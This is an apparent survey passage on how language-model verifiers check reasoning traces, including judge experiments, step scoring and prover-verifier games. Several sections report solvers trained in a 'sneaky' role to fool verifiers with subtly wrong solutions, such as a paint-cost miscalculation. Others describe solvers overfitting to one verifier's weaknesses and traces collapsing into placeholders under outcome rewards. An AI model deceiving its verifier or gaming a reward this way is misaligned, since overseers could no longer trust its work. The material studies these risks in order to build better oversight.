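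Tu and colleagues tested whether traces help language models judge answers. Four solvers (three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1) wrote a trace and a short answer to each question. Up to ten judges then saw each answer, once with its trace and once without. Each judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing out any reasoning. Since "uncertain" counts as a rejection, some rejections may express only doubt.

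The study classifies GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong judges and the other seven as weak, based on their size and how well they answer factual questions themselves. The table gives results for 500 short factual questions from Natural Questions. The study reports error rates as shares of all answers. They are converted here into shares of the wrong answers and shares of the correct ones.

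| Trace written by | Judge | Wrong answers accepted, no trace | Wrong answers accepted, with trace | Correct answers rejected, no trace | Correct answers rejected, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
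| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23% | 91% | 26% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% | 87% | 6% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 94% | 22% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 63% | 8% | 22% |

Traces from Qwen3-8B, a small model, made the weak judges accept more wrong answers. When Qwen3-8B was also the judge, its acceptance raised the odds that an answer was correct by a factor of 1.7 without the trace but only 1.1 with it. Most of the verdicts it changed were on wrong answers, which it rejected without the trace and accepted with it.

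Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much stricter when given the same traces. Its acceptance of an answer multiplied the odds that the answer was correct by 7.4, up from 3.2 without the trace, but it also rejected 44% of the correct answers. Its verdicts were right 84.0% of the time with the trace and 75.8% without. Rejecting every answer would have been right 76.8% of the time, so Claude beat that policy only with the trace. The traces did not help GPT-4o.

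Traces by DeepSeek-V3.1 misled every judge. GPT-4o accepted 87% of the wrong answers, five times as many as without the trace. Claude accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones. The factor for its acceptance fell from 7.9 to 1.2, so its judgement lost almost all its value.

Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong. The traces may also differ in how much doubt they express. When Qwen3-8B was asked when Toyota first came to the United States, it answered 1958, but its trace included a remark that some sources might say 1957, the expected answer. A strong judge can use such a remark, much as the verifier in the gauge example used the log of whether the solver had looked. If DeepSeek's traces contain fewer of these remarks, a strong judge has less information to use. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

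In mathematics, traces can lead weak judges to accept more wrong answers. One test used 70 correct and 70 wrong answers to problems harder than those in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Qwen3-8B accepted 37 of the wrong answers without the trace and 59 with it, and GPT-4o accepted one without it and six with it. On GSM8K itself, seeing its own traces raised Qwen3-8B's share of correct verdicts from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94.0% of the answers were correct, and with the traces it accepted 99.0% of all answers, so it hardly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

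These judges had to give a verdict immediately, so the experiment measured their first impression of a trace, not what they could find by working through it. Many systems still use models as judges this way because a one-word verdict takes little compute.

### Sentences that have nothing to do with the answer

To find out what the judges were reacting to, Tu and colleagues took 500 traces, 44.8% of which led to correct answers, and added the same four statements to each. The statements were true but irrelevant, for example that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The researchers did not change the answers or the original reasoning.

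Putting the statements at the start of the trace lowered the share of answers accepted from 48.6% to 18.4% for GPT-4o, from 91.0% to 61.0% for Qwen3-8B, and from 24.4% to 1.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1. DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore rejected at least 97% of the correct answers. When the statements came at the end of the trace, acceptance fell less for GPT-4o (to 39.2%) and Qwen3-8B (to 86.0%).

The off-topic statements here were identical in every trace, so they gave no information about which answers were correct. In ordinary use, it is reasonable to be suspicious of a trace that goes off topic, since a solver that does this unprompted may be malfunctioning.

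Tu and colleagues conclude that judges respond to both fluency and factual accuracy, though the evidence is stronger for fluency. When all four statements at the start were false ("once every 100 days"), Qwen3-8B accepted even fewer answers than it had with true statements (47.6%), but GPT-4o accepted slightly more (23.4%).

### Surprise at the trace and at the answer

A verifier can get a signal from a trace without giving a verdict at all. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model read another's output and measure how surprising it finds each token. Their score, cross-model perplexity, is

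exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(token t | question, earlier tokens)),

where T is the number of tokens and p is the reading model's probability. If the reading model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the score is 4. A high score suggests that the solver has made a mistake.

The AUROC measures how well the score separates wrong answers from correct ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. On GSM8K, the average AUROC across eight pairs of small models was 0.663 when every token of the trace was scored and 0.618 when only the tokens of the final answer were. The full trace did better in six pairs and the answer alone in two.

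Gorbett and Jana infer that the final answer carries most of the signal and that a verifier could score it alone without processing the trace. The formula doesn't support the second inference. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so the verifier seems to have read the trace before scoring the answer. The comparison therefore shows where in the text the surprise occurs. Tu and colleagues instead compared judges with and without the trace.

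Both averages are low. The solver's own uncertainty about its output, which needs no second model, reached 0.623 on the same pairs. Over a larger set of 15 pairs, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.623, while having the verifier solve the problem and compare answers reached 0.898. The verifiers in these pairs were all better at the problems than the solvers, which favours solving, and writing out a solution takes far more compute than reading one. Still, when the verifier could solve the problem itself, measuring its perplexity on the trace worked much less well than having it solve the problem.

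Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is, so it also has the same weakness as the judges in the previous experiment. It rises for a correct step in unusual words but not for a fluent error that the verifier would have made itself.

### Scores for individual steps

A verifier can judge each step of a trace separately instead of judging the trace as a whole. The best-known early work is *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman and colleagues (2023). According to *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* by Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), a version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems, and people marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. A neutral step might be valid but pointless, or subtly misleading. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, lets researchers train a process reward model, which predicts the marks on new solutions.

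Marking steps by hand takes a lot of work, so later methods score each step using final answers, which are easier to check. An outcome reward model reads the trace up to some step and predicts whether the final answer will be right. If the prediction drops sharply after a step, that step is suspect. Math-Shepherd has a model complete the solution several times from a given step and records how many completions reach the right answer.

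Ton and colleagues show how both methods can fail to locate an error. They had Llama-3-8B calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y for large random numbers. It got the first two steps right 80% and 98% of the time, but the sum only 42% of the time, with most failures occurring when one number was large and the other small. The outcome model could apparently predict these failures from x and y, so its average prediction stayed at 0.24 through all three steps and didn't indicate where the error occurred. Math-Shepherd gave the correct early steps low scores because only about 6% of the completions that started from them ended in a right answer.

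Their alternative scores a step by how much it helps to predict the correct answer. If A is the correct final answer and Sⱼ is the trace up to step j, the gain from step j is

average of log p(A | Sⱼ) − average of log p(A | Sⱼ₋₁).

Another language model, the supervisor, estimates these probabilities after being trained to predict A from partial traces. In the arithmetic test, the average gains for the three steps were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027, which correctly identifies the addition as the faulty step. When used to detect individual errors, the method flagged 51% of the wrong steps and 2% of the correct ones. Math-Shepherd flagged 99% of the wrong steps but also 86% of the correct ones.

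Ton and colleagues call the gain mutual information, but for an arithmetic question the mutual information is zero at every step. The supervisor measures usable information, so a different supervisor could give different gains for the same trace. The gain can also be negative in a single case, like other pointwise values.

A step's usefulness also differs from its validity. On PRM800K, the average gain was 0.168 for steps that people had marked correct, 0.058 for incorrect steps and −0.011 for neutral ones. Incorrect steps helped the supervisor more than neutral ones did, perhaps because a step with an error can still move the solution in the right direction.

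On a balanced sample of correct and incorrect PRM800K steps, the method flagged 84% of the incorrect steps and 37% of the correct ones. The outcome model flagged 55% and 18%, respectively. Neither is accurate enough to be the only basis for accepting a whole solution. If mistakes on different steps were independent, a solution with ten correct steps would receive at least one false flag 99% of the time from the method and 86% of the time from the outcome model.

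Calculating the gain requires the correct final answer, which a verifier doesn't have for a new problem. The method is therefore a tool for finding which operations a solver gets wrong, for example to choose what to train it on next.

### Step checkers that learn from examples

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ask how many examples a learner needs before it can check steps reliably. Their verifier goes through a trace one step at a time and checks whether each step is a legitimate inference from the problem and the earlier steps. It accepts the trace if every step passes and otherwise reports the first step that fails.

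They begin with what they call a simple verifier. The learner sees traces from some source, each with its first faulty step marked, and must choose from a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. It picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on the examples. A candidate that errs on at least a fraction ε of traces would survive m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Adding this up over all the candidates shows that

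m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough to bring the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, this is about 1,700 traces.

The guarantee covers only new traces from the same source, and using the verifier can change the source. Suppose that every faulty trace among the examples contains an arithmetic slip. A candidate verifier that checks only arithmetic then classifies every example correctly. A solver told that its third step failed may replace the calculation with "by symmetry, the total is 40", which contains no arithmetic to check, and the verifier accepts it. Even without any intent to deceive, a solver that keeps revising until something passes is led by the verifier's feedback to write traces unlike those in the training data. Repeated attempts would weaken the guarantee even without this shift, as they did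 when GPT-4 checked its own Game of 24 answers.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a trustable verifier as one that, for all but a small fraction of problems, rejects every faulty trace. The guarantee still depends on the problems resembling those in training, but it no longer depends on any assumption about the traces.

Learning such a verifier requires better examples. For each training problem, the learner receives all of a reference solver's correct traces, and there must be only a few of them. These traces form a tree that branches wherever two of them diverge. The learner creates a negative example for every possible step that leaves the tree. Any faulty trace leaves the tree somewhere, so a verifier that rejects all of these first departures rejects every faulty trace for that problem. The formula for m stays the same, but m now counts problems, each of which can produce many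 examples. If a problem has one correct trace of 20 steps and there are 1,000 possible steps at each point, the learner must match about 20,000 judgements.

To achieve this certainty, the verifier rejects any correct trace that the reference solver didn't produce. When each problem has a single reference trace, such strict checking is also no easier than solving, because anyone can use the verifier to solve a problem by trying each possible next step until one passes. With 1,000 options at each of 20 steps, this takes at most 20,000 tries.

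The equivalence no longer holds if the verifier can wait until a faulty trace is complete before rejecting it. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a formula with exactly one satisfying assignment, where each step of the trace sets one variable. The finished trace is an ordinary certificate that the verifier can check quickly, although no efficient method of finding it is known.

Most problems have many correct solutions, and the learner may see only one of them per problem, chosen at random. In this case, Balcan and colleagues let the verifier accept a trace only if every candidate consistent with the examples accepts it. Because the perfect verifier is among those candidates, no faulty trace can pass. But the number of examples needed grows with |H| instead of its logarithm, and they show that this growth is unavoidable in general. With a million candidates, their bound for accepting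 90% of the correct traces on 99% of problems is about 700 million examples, compared with 1,700 for the simple verifier.

All these results assume that the set of candidate verifiers contains a perfect one, which is hard to defend for reasoning in ordinary language. The basic definition also requires only that each step be legitimate, not that the trace complete the proof, so a list of true statements that never reaches the answer could pass.

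### Checks on a running trace

Programs can check some steps without learning from examples, but only if the steps are in a form they can parse. Traces from current models are long and untidy, with false starts and reversals. *interwhen* (Bhat, Chanda and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by asking the solver to restate its progress so far.

The system copies the trace at regular intervals, for example after a set number of paragraphs. It appends a short instruction to the copy, and the solver continues the copy by writing its current state in a fixed format. A program checks this statement while the solver continues the original trace. If the check passes, the original trace continues without interruption. If it fails, the system discards everything the solver has written since the copy was made, inserts a description of the error and lets the solver continue from there. If checks still fail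 after five retries, the system returns no solution.

The checks depend on the task. In a maze, where the question may be how many right turns the path from start to finish takes, a program replays the moves to check whether any goes through a wall and whether the count of turns is correct. For questions about a map described in words, a logic solver tests whether each claim is compatible with the description. For logic puzzles about who lives in which house, the logic solver tests the assignments made so far. For programs in Lean, a language also used for formal proofs, the check is whether the code compiles.

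The table compares the percentage of correct answers from a single unchecked trace, four separate traces and interwhen. In one version with four traces, the same model acts as a critic and picks an answer. In the other, a problem counts as solved if any of the four answers is correct, which is the best any method of choosing among them could achieve.

| Task | Solver | Single trace | Four traces, critic picks | Four traces, any correct | interwhen |
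|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Qwen3-30B | 88.5 | 88.6 | 91.2 | 98.6 |
| Maze | QwQ-32B | 85.8 | 87.1 | 94.7 | 87.8 |
| Map | Qwen3-30B | 74.7 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Map | QwQ-32B | 74.9 | 74.7 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Hardest logic puzzles | Qwen3-30B | 79.2 | 70.3 | 97.4 | 89.6 |
| Hardest logic puzzles | QwQ-32B | 19.3 | 20.8 | 38.5 | 26.0 |
| Lean programs | Qwen3-30B | 56.1 | 56.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
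| Lean programs | QwQ-32B | 56.1 | 53.4 | 79.9 | 75.7 |

In every row, interwhen improved on the single trace while using 0.9 to 1.6 times as many tokens, compared with about four times as many for four traces. The critic raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points, so most of the value of the extra traces was lost because it couldn't identify the correct one.

Bhat and colleagues argue that checking the process helps most when it tests something that a check of the final answer would miss. For example, a maze answer gives only the number of turns, while the trace contains the moves. On the logic puzzles, the intermediate and final checks test the same thing, so a user might as well generate several solutions and check each one at the end. The results mostly fit this account. Interwhen beat the best possible choice among four traces in both map comparisons and one maze comparison, but it fell well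 short with QwQ-32B on the maze.

The system gives the solver the kind of feedback that undermines a verifier trained on typical traces. Its checks are more robust because they are fixed programs, which reject a move through a wall however the solver words it. The design also allows a language model to do the checking, but rewording could then change the verdict.

Even so, 12.5% of Qwen3-30B's answers on the map questions were wrong or missing. Some errors could get through because the check tests whether a claim contradicts the description, not whether the claim follows from it. For example, if the description says that the park and the cinema are both north of the school, the claim that the cinema is north of the park passes because it contradicts nothing, but it may be false. A stricter check would use the logic solver to test whether the description rules out the claim being false. Compilation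 is an even weaker test of a program, since code that compiles can compute the wrong thing.

The restated state is also a new intermediate output written by the solver. If it is tidier than the solver's actual reasoning, the program checks the restatement rather than that reasoning.

### When checked steps establish the answer

The maze example shows what a trace needs for checks of its steps to prove the answer. Suppose the solver lists the moves from start to finish and says that the route has three right turns.

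The verifier must be able to check every step with a test that no false step passes. Here, that means replaying each move and classifying each turn. For 47 × 86, it means doing three small calculations. Anything a step relies on must appear in the problem or in an earlier step, or be a rule the verifier already accepts. The argument about Lee's schedule fails this requirement because it relies on an unstated walking time. If the verifier checks only a sample of the steps, it will usually miss a single false one, as in the parity example.

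The steps must also be enough to establish the answer. A list of legal moves with correctly counted turns does not establish the number of turns in the whole route if it stops one corner before the finish. Checking each move separately cannot reveal this gap, so the verifier also has to compare the ends of the list with the start and finish of the maze. In a proof by cases, it has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

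Finally, the answer must follow from the steps and answer the question. A solver may correctly count three right turns but report four, or report only the right turns when the question asked for all turns.

A trace that meets these requirements is a certificate, whether the solver used it to find the answer or wrote it afterwards. How the trace was produced matters only to a verifier that treats it as evidence of how the solver worked, as the judges of factual answers did. A trace that fails the requirements does not show whether the answer is correct. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 is an invalid step, but it gives the correct answer, 1/4.

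Reasoning alone can't make some answers checkable. The year Toyota came to the United States doesn't follow from anything in the question, so if a solver writes "I remember that it was 1957", the verifier can't check that step. A reference to a document that the verifier can look up and has reason to trust would help the verifier more than further recollection.

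## Training solvers to write checkable solutions

Few reasoning traces amount to certificates, because the usual training of language models doesn't require them. In reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, a model attempts each problem several times, a program compares its final answers with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Two traces that end in the same answer receive the same reward, even if one gives every calculation and the other skips half of them.

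Such a reward favours a step only if writing it helps the solver. A solver that can multiply 47 by 86 directly gets no extra reward for writing out the three smaller calculations that a weaker reader needs. If it can answer without any working, the reward does not constrain the trace.

### Traces under outcome rewards

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, followed what happens to traces during this kind of training. They used two measures. For the causal importance of reasoning, they cut the trace off after k tokens and make the model answer at once. If pₖ is the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and p_T the probability after the full trace of T tokens, the score is

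CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is 0 if the model gives its answer the same probability wherever the trace stops, which suggests that it had settled on the answer before it started writing.

To measure the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), they delete the answer from the trace and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, follow the remaining steps to an answer, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

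Yu and colleagues deliberately chose a strong model to follow the traces. If it cannot follow a trace, a weaker verifier probably can't either, but its success is only weak evidence that a weaker one could. SR also requires more of a trace than most verifiers need, since they normally have the question. And a trace that leads clearly to a wrong answer can still score 1.

After Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, was trained separately on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, the causal importance of its reasoning traces fell on 19 tasks and their sufficiency fell on 17. On matrix puzzles, for example, the model's accuracy could rise while its traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate matrices. By the end of its training on a number puzzle, another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

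Yu and colleagues trained further copies of the models to answer directly, to test whether the models needed their traces. Compared with the copies that wrote traces, these were on average about 5 points more accurate on tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, and 18 points less accurate on the other tasks.

Outcome rewards can therefore improve traces when the solver needs them to solve the task. Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest level of a competition mathematics problem set, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

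Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. On eight tasks with scores near zero, they first trained the model to imitate traces by a stronger model, o3-mini, and then applied the outcome reward. With no examples, sufficiency ended below 0.1. With 64 examples per task it reached about 0.65, and with 512 about 0.75, and final accuracy rose too. The other remedy adds one of the scores to the reward:

reward = outcome + α · SR, or reward = outcome + β · CIR.

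Rewarding either sufficiency or causal importance generally raised both scores and left accuracy roughly unchanged. Sufficiency is more relevant for a verifier that checks every step, while causal importance is more relevant for one that treats the trace as evidence of how the solver worked.

### Accurate solvers and weaker readers

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) directly tested whether weaker models can use reasoning traces. They collected 84,396 traces by 12 open models, gave two small models openings of different lengths from each correct trace, and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem. A trace's transfer utility is the small models' average success rate across these openings.

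High accuracy does not guarantee that a model's traces will be usable by weaker models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models (81%) but came eleventh on transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models write the least useful traces, and report a rank correlation of −0.39. Their conclusion is too strong because Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy, came first on transfer utility, and the overall rankings of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17.

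They also had weak models judge whether whole traces were correct. On mathematics problems, the traces of models with high transfer utility were easier to judge, mainly because the judges raised fewer false alarms. On the solvers' own errors, the judges' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.63 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.47 for the larger and more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for trace length. They suggest that the judges lacked facts that no trace could supply.

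### The first prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game trains the verifier along with the solver, or prover. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for yes-or-no questions. The game rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the solver whenever the verifier answers "yes", so the solver helps the verifier when "yes" is right and tries to deceive it when "yes" is wrong.

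Anil and colleagues prove that the game works when the verifier commits to a strategy before seeing the question and the solver then responds as well as it can. The equilibria of this game are exactly the complete and sound protocols, provided the verifier is capable of carrying one out. If the solver commits first instead, its best choice is to send uninformative messages, because the verifier would use any information to catch its false claims. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that question, so it never learns to check anything.

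One of their experiments used 10 by 10 images of red and blue cells, each containing a small plus sign. The verifier had to name the colour of the plus but could look at only part of the image, and the solver's message indicated where to look. Anil and colleagues then froze the trained verifier and kept training the solver against it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and no false ones. When they optimised the messages directly, it accepted about 1% of the false claims. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative solver accepted all the false claims, because its training had included no messages designed to support false claims and so gave it no incentive to check.

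### Helpful and sneaky solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to written solutions of school arithmetic problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. A single solver plays either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its instructions. It is meant to convince the verifier in both roles, with correct solutions when helpful and wrong ones when sneaky. The verifier, a much smaller model, scores each solution. Each round has two phases.

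1. The verifier starts afresh from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original solver and from the solvers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.
2. The solver also starts afresh. It receives a role at random for each problem, writes several solutions, and learns from a reward that depends on the role, the verifier's scores and the known answer.

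Suppose the solver's attempts at a problem average a score of 0.2, and one attempt scores 0.9, which is 0.7 above the average. In the helpful role, this attempt earns +0.7 if it is correct and −0.7 if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, the signs are reversed. An attempt that scores below the average earns −1 in either role, even if the helpful solver got the answer right. This reward puts being convincing ahead of being correct, contrary to the theory behind the game, but Kirchner and colleagues found it worked better in practice.

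They also tried a reward that put correctness first. Under that reward, the two roles quickly developed different styles, and a very small model could tell which role had written a solution. A verifier trained on such solutions can score well by recognising the style, without checking any arithmetic. With the reward that worked, the roles were also easy to tell apart in the first round, but they were almost indistinguishable by the last.

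Strict completeness requires the helpful solver to be right on every problem and the verifier to accept every one of its solutions. Strict soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution that any solver of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the equilibria have both properties if the solver can be any function. For neural networks, they aim only for a verifier that accepts correct solutions at a high rate and resists the attacks they tried.

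The sneaky solutions did become subtler. In one from a late round, two people split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution's only mistake is to calculate 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and concludes that each person pays $100 instead of $75.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training went well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the solver's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solver wrote rambling solutions, perhaps because such a small verifier cannot check the arithmetic at all. When the verifier was as large as the solver, it didn't become more robust from round to round, and the solutions were again hard to read.

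### People with 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written for a small model to check are also easy for people to check. They asked 75 people to judge each solution within 45 seconds, without a calculator or paper, and collected nearly 16,000 verdicts.

When the solver was trained only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People judged them less accurately and more slowly than the original model's solutions. By contrast, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solver's solutions over the rounds of the game. By the end, these were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

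But the helpful solver remained less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports accuracies of about 60% for the helpful solver and 80% for the other, so making solutions easy to judge loses about one correct answer in four. This loss may be worth accepting if a wrong answer does harm and the user can check only briefly, but hardly if a program can check the answers.

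The wrong solutions in this test were unintended errors by the helpful solver. The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to check comes from a pilot study in which ten participants judged the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy fell in later rounds, but Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could also explain the drop.

### One model solves, another rewrites

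The tax may arise because the same text has to give the solver room to explore and the verifier a tidy argument. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating these two purposes, partly because training a solver to make its working look good might also teach it to hide its intentions. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* does this by first training a solver s only for correct answers, then keeping it fixed. A translator τ receives the problem x and the solver's solution s(x), and writes a new solution τ(s(x)) for the verifier.

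The translator is faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even when that answer is wrong, so the solver's mistakes no longer count against the translator. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer and writes a solution that supports a different one, and the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The paper proves that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier's check is complete and sound.

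The experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. The table gives their accuracy on 1,024 school arithmetic problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| The same solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the problems, so the tax nearly disappeared. But this was easy to achieve, because the translator's instructions included the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer. A translator that wrote only that answer would have scored just as well in this table. The paper's only evidence that the solutions became easier to check is some samples and the impression that they grew shorter and more structured, and nobody tested them on people.

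The 22.3% probably overstates the usual tax. The ordinary game ran for only four rounds and used different models and a different training method than Kirchner and colleagues did. Its solver also had to write the checkable solution without any rough working first, which the paper acknowledges may explain part of the gap.

### What the translator may change

The reward penalises the translator if its final answer differs from the solver's. A user can make the same comparison on every new problem with a simple program, so a changed answer is easy to catch. The translator is also instructed to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward does not compare the two arguments, so changed steps could go unnoticed.

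The translator can therefore replace a bad argument with a valid one. If the solver simplified 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, the translator could divide both numbers by 16 and reach the same 1/4. This is harmless if the verifier only has to check whether the answer is right, since the new steps prove that it is. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the solver can simplify fractions, so that person should also read the original trace.

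Training can also lead the translator to leave steps out. In one sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. Before training, the faithful translator repeated both steps. After eight rounds, it wrote only the first step and then gave 168 as the answer. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same steps and gave 126. The paper presents the shorter solution as an improvement, but the verifier now has to detect the missing addition and do it itself. One sample cannot show how common this is, but it shows that the training allows it.

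When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to justify a wrong answer, and the reward somewhat favours convincing justifications. On these problems, a translation that scores above average loses points in proportion to its standardised score, while one that scores below average loses a flat 2 points. With four attempts per problem, as in the experiment, the standardised score cannot exceed about 1.7, so an above-average translation always loses less. The verifier must therefore guard against convincing justifications of wrong answers.

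### Overfitting to one verifier

Training a solver against a verifier may teach it to get high scores from that verifier rather than to write checkable solutions. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the solver only for the verifier's score, it learned in the early rounds to write solutions that scored highly, but fewer than 20% of them were correct. Including the known answer in the reward prevents this, but the solver may still write correct solutions in a form that suits only this verifier, and the verifier may still accept wrong solutions of a kind it was not trained on.

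Each round of the game trains a new verifier on the sneaky solver's latest successful deceptions, along with older ones to guard against their return. In the decoupled game, the latest round always supplies more than half of the examples. To test whether this helped, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against the finished verifiers, using three different rewards. The later the verifier's round, the more training the attackers needed to beat it. When verifiers had a hundredth of the solver's computing power, no attacker beat one from after the initial round within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers a tenth of that size remained beatable until the fourth round.

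This shows that deception became harder, but it doesn't establish soundness. An attacker with more resources or a better method might still succeed, and sneaky solvers expose only the weaknesses they happen to find during training.

A verifier not used in training provides a more independent test if its weaknesses differ from those of the training verifier. Suppose two verifiers each miss 10% of flaws, and the solver has learned to produce only flaws that the first one misses. The second verifier catches 90% of these flaws if its misses are independent of the first one's, but only 50% if it shares half of the first one's misses.

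The people in the 45-second test were outside verifiers of this kind, and their improvement is the best evidence that the solver learned more than the small model's preferences. GPT-4's piece-by-piece grading of sneaky solutions gives some further support. The average grade rose over the rounds, but the worst piece of each solution still received a very low grade, so GPT-4 could apparently still find flaws that had fooled the small verifier.

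The other experiments have weaker checks. Yu and colleagues rewarded traces for satisfying GPT-4o-mini and then measured the improvement with the same model. A solver could exploit this reward by copying the question into the trace, but the improvement remained after they removed such copies. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, gave almost the same scores (a correlation of 0.97), but it comes from the same company, and the comparison used traces from training with outcome rewards alone. Roytburg and colleagues found that different weak models largely agree on whose traces are useful, but none of those solvers had been trained with rewards from any of the weak models. Models that agree about ordinary traces may disagree once a solver has learned to exploit one of them.

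All of these games also need training problems with known answers, because the reward depends on whether each solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a solver that learns to write clearly on such problems will also write clearly on problems without known answers, but they trained and tested on a single set of school arithmetic problems.

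## The verifier's own reasoning and the use of a fixed budget

A verifier can also write its own intermediate output by working through a solution before giving a verdict. Its notes may contain mistakes and add no information about C, but they can help it use the information it already has.

### Steps written before the verdict

A language model sends its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If the first token it writes is the verdict, the whole check has to fit in one pass. If it writes an intermediate result first, it can read that result on the next pass and continue from there, so it can spread a long calculation over many passes.

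In the parity example, suppose a verifier can read everything but can combine only two symbols per pass. It can't find the parity of 16 bits in one pass, but if it writes down the running parities itself, it needs 15 passes to find the parity and one more to compare it with the announced bit. This method doesn't help the verifier that may read only 8 symbols, because computing the running parities requires reading all of X.

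Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Verifiers*, compared verifiers that score a solution immediately with verifiers that reason in writing first. They trained small models from Google's Gemma family on correct and incorrect solutions. Their reasoning verifier writes a rationale, then judges whether the solution is correct by answering "Yes" or "No". Its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 rationales.

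In one problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find the percentage of the time she spent editing. The solution divides 90 by the total of 7.5 hours and answers 12%. A classifier that scored the solution directly gave it a score of 0.841. The reasoning verifier converted the 90 minutes to 1.5 hours, got 20%, and gave the solution an average score of 0.25.

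Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 16 solutions to each school arithmetic problem from GSM8K, and a verifier picked the one it scored highest. Using a verifier that wrote out its reasoning raised accuracy from 73% for a single solution to 93.4%. Verifiers that answered "Yes" or "No" without a rationale did about as well as ordinary classifiers or slightly better, so most of the reasoning verifier's advantage over classifiers came from the written steps.

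The verifier's accuracy also depended on the rationales used to train it. For the arithmetic problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote these rationales. The trained verifier picked a right answer 91.7% of the time if Gemini could compare each solution with a correct one while writing, and 87.8% of the time if Gemini could not. The more accurate verifier thus learned from rationales informed by correct solutions, which it would not have when checking a new problem.

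### Harder problems and stronger solvers

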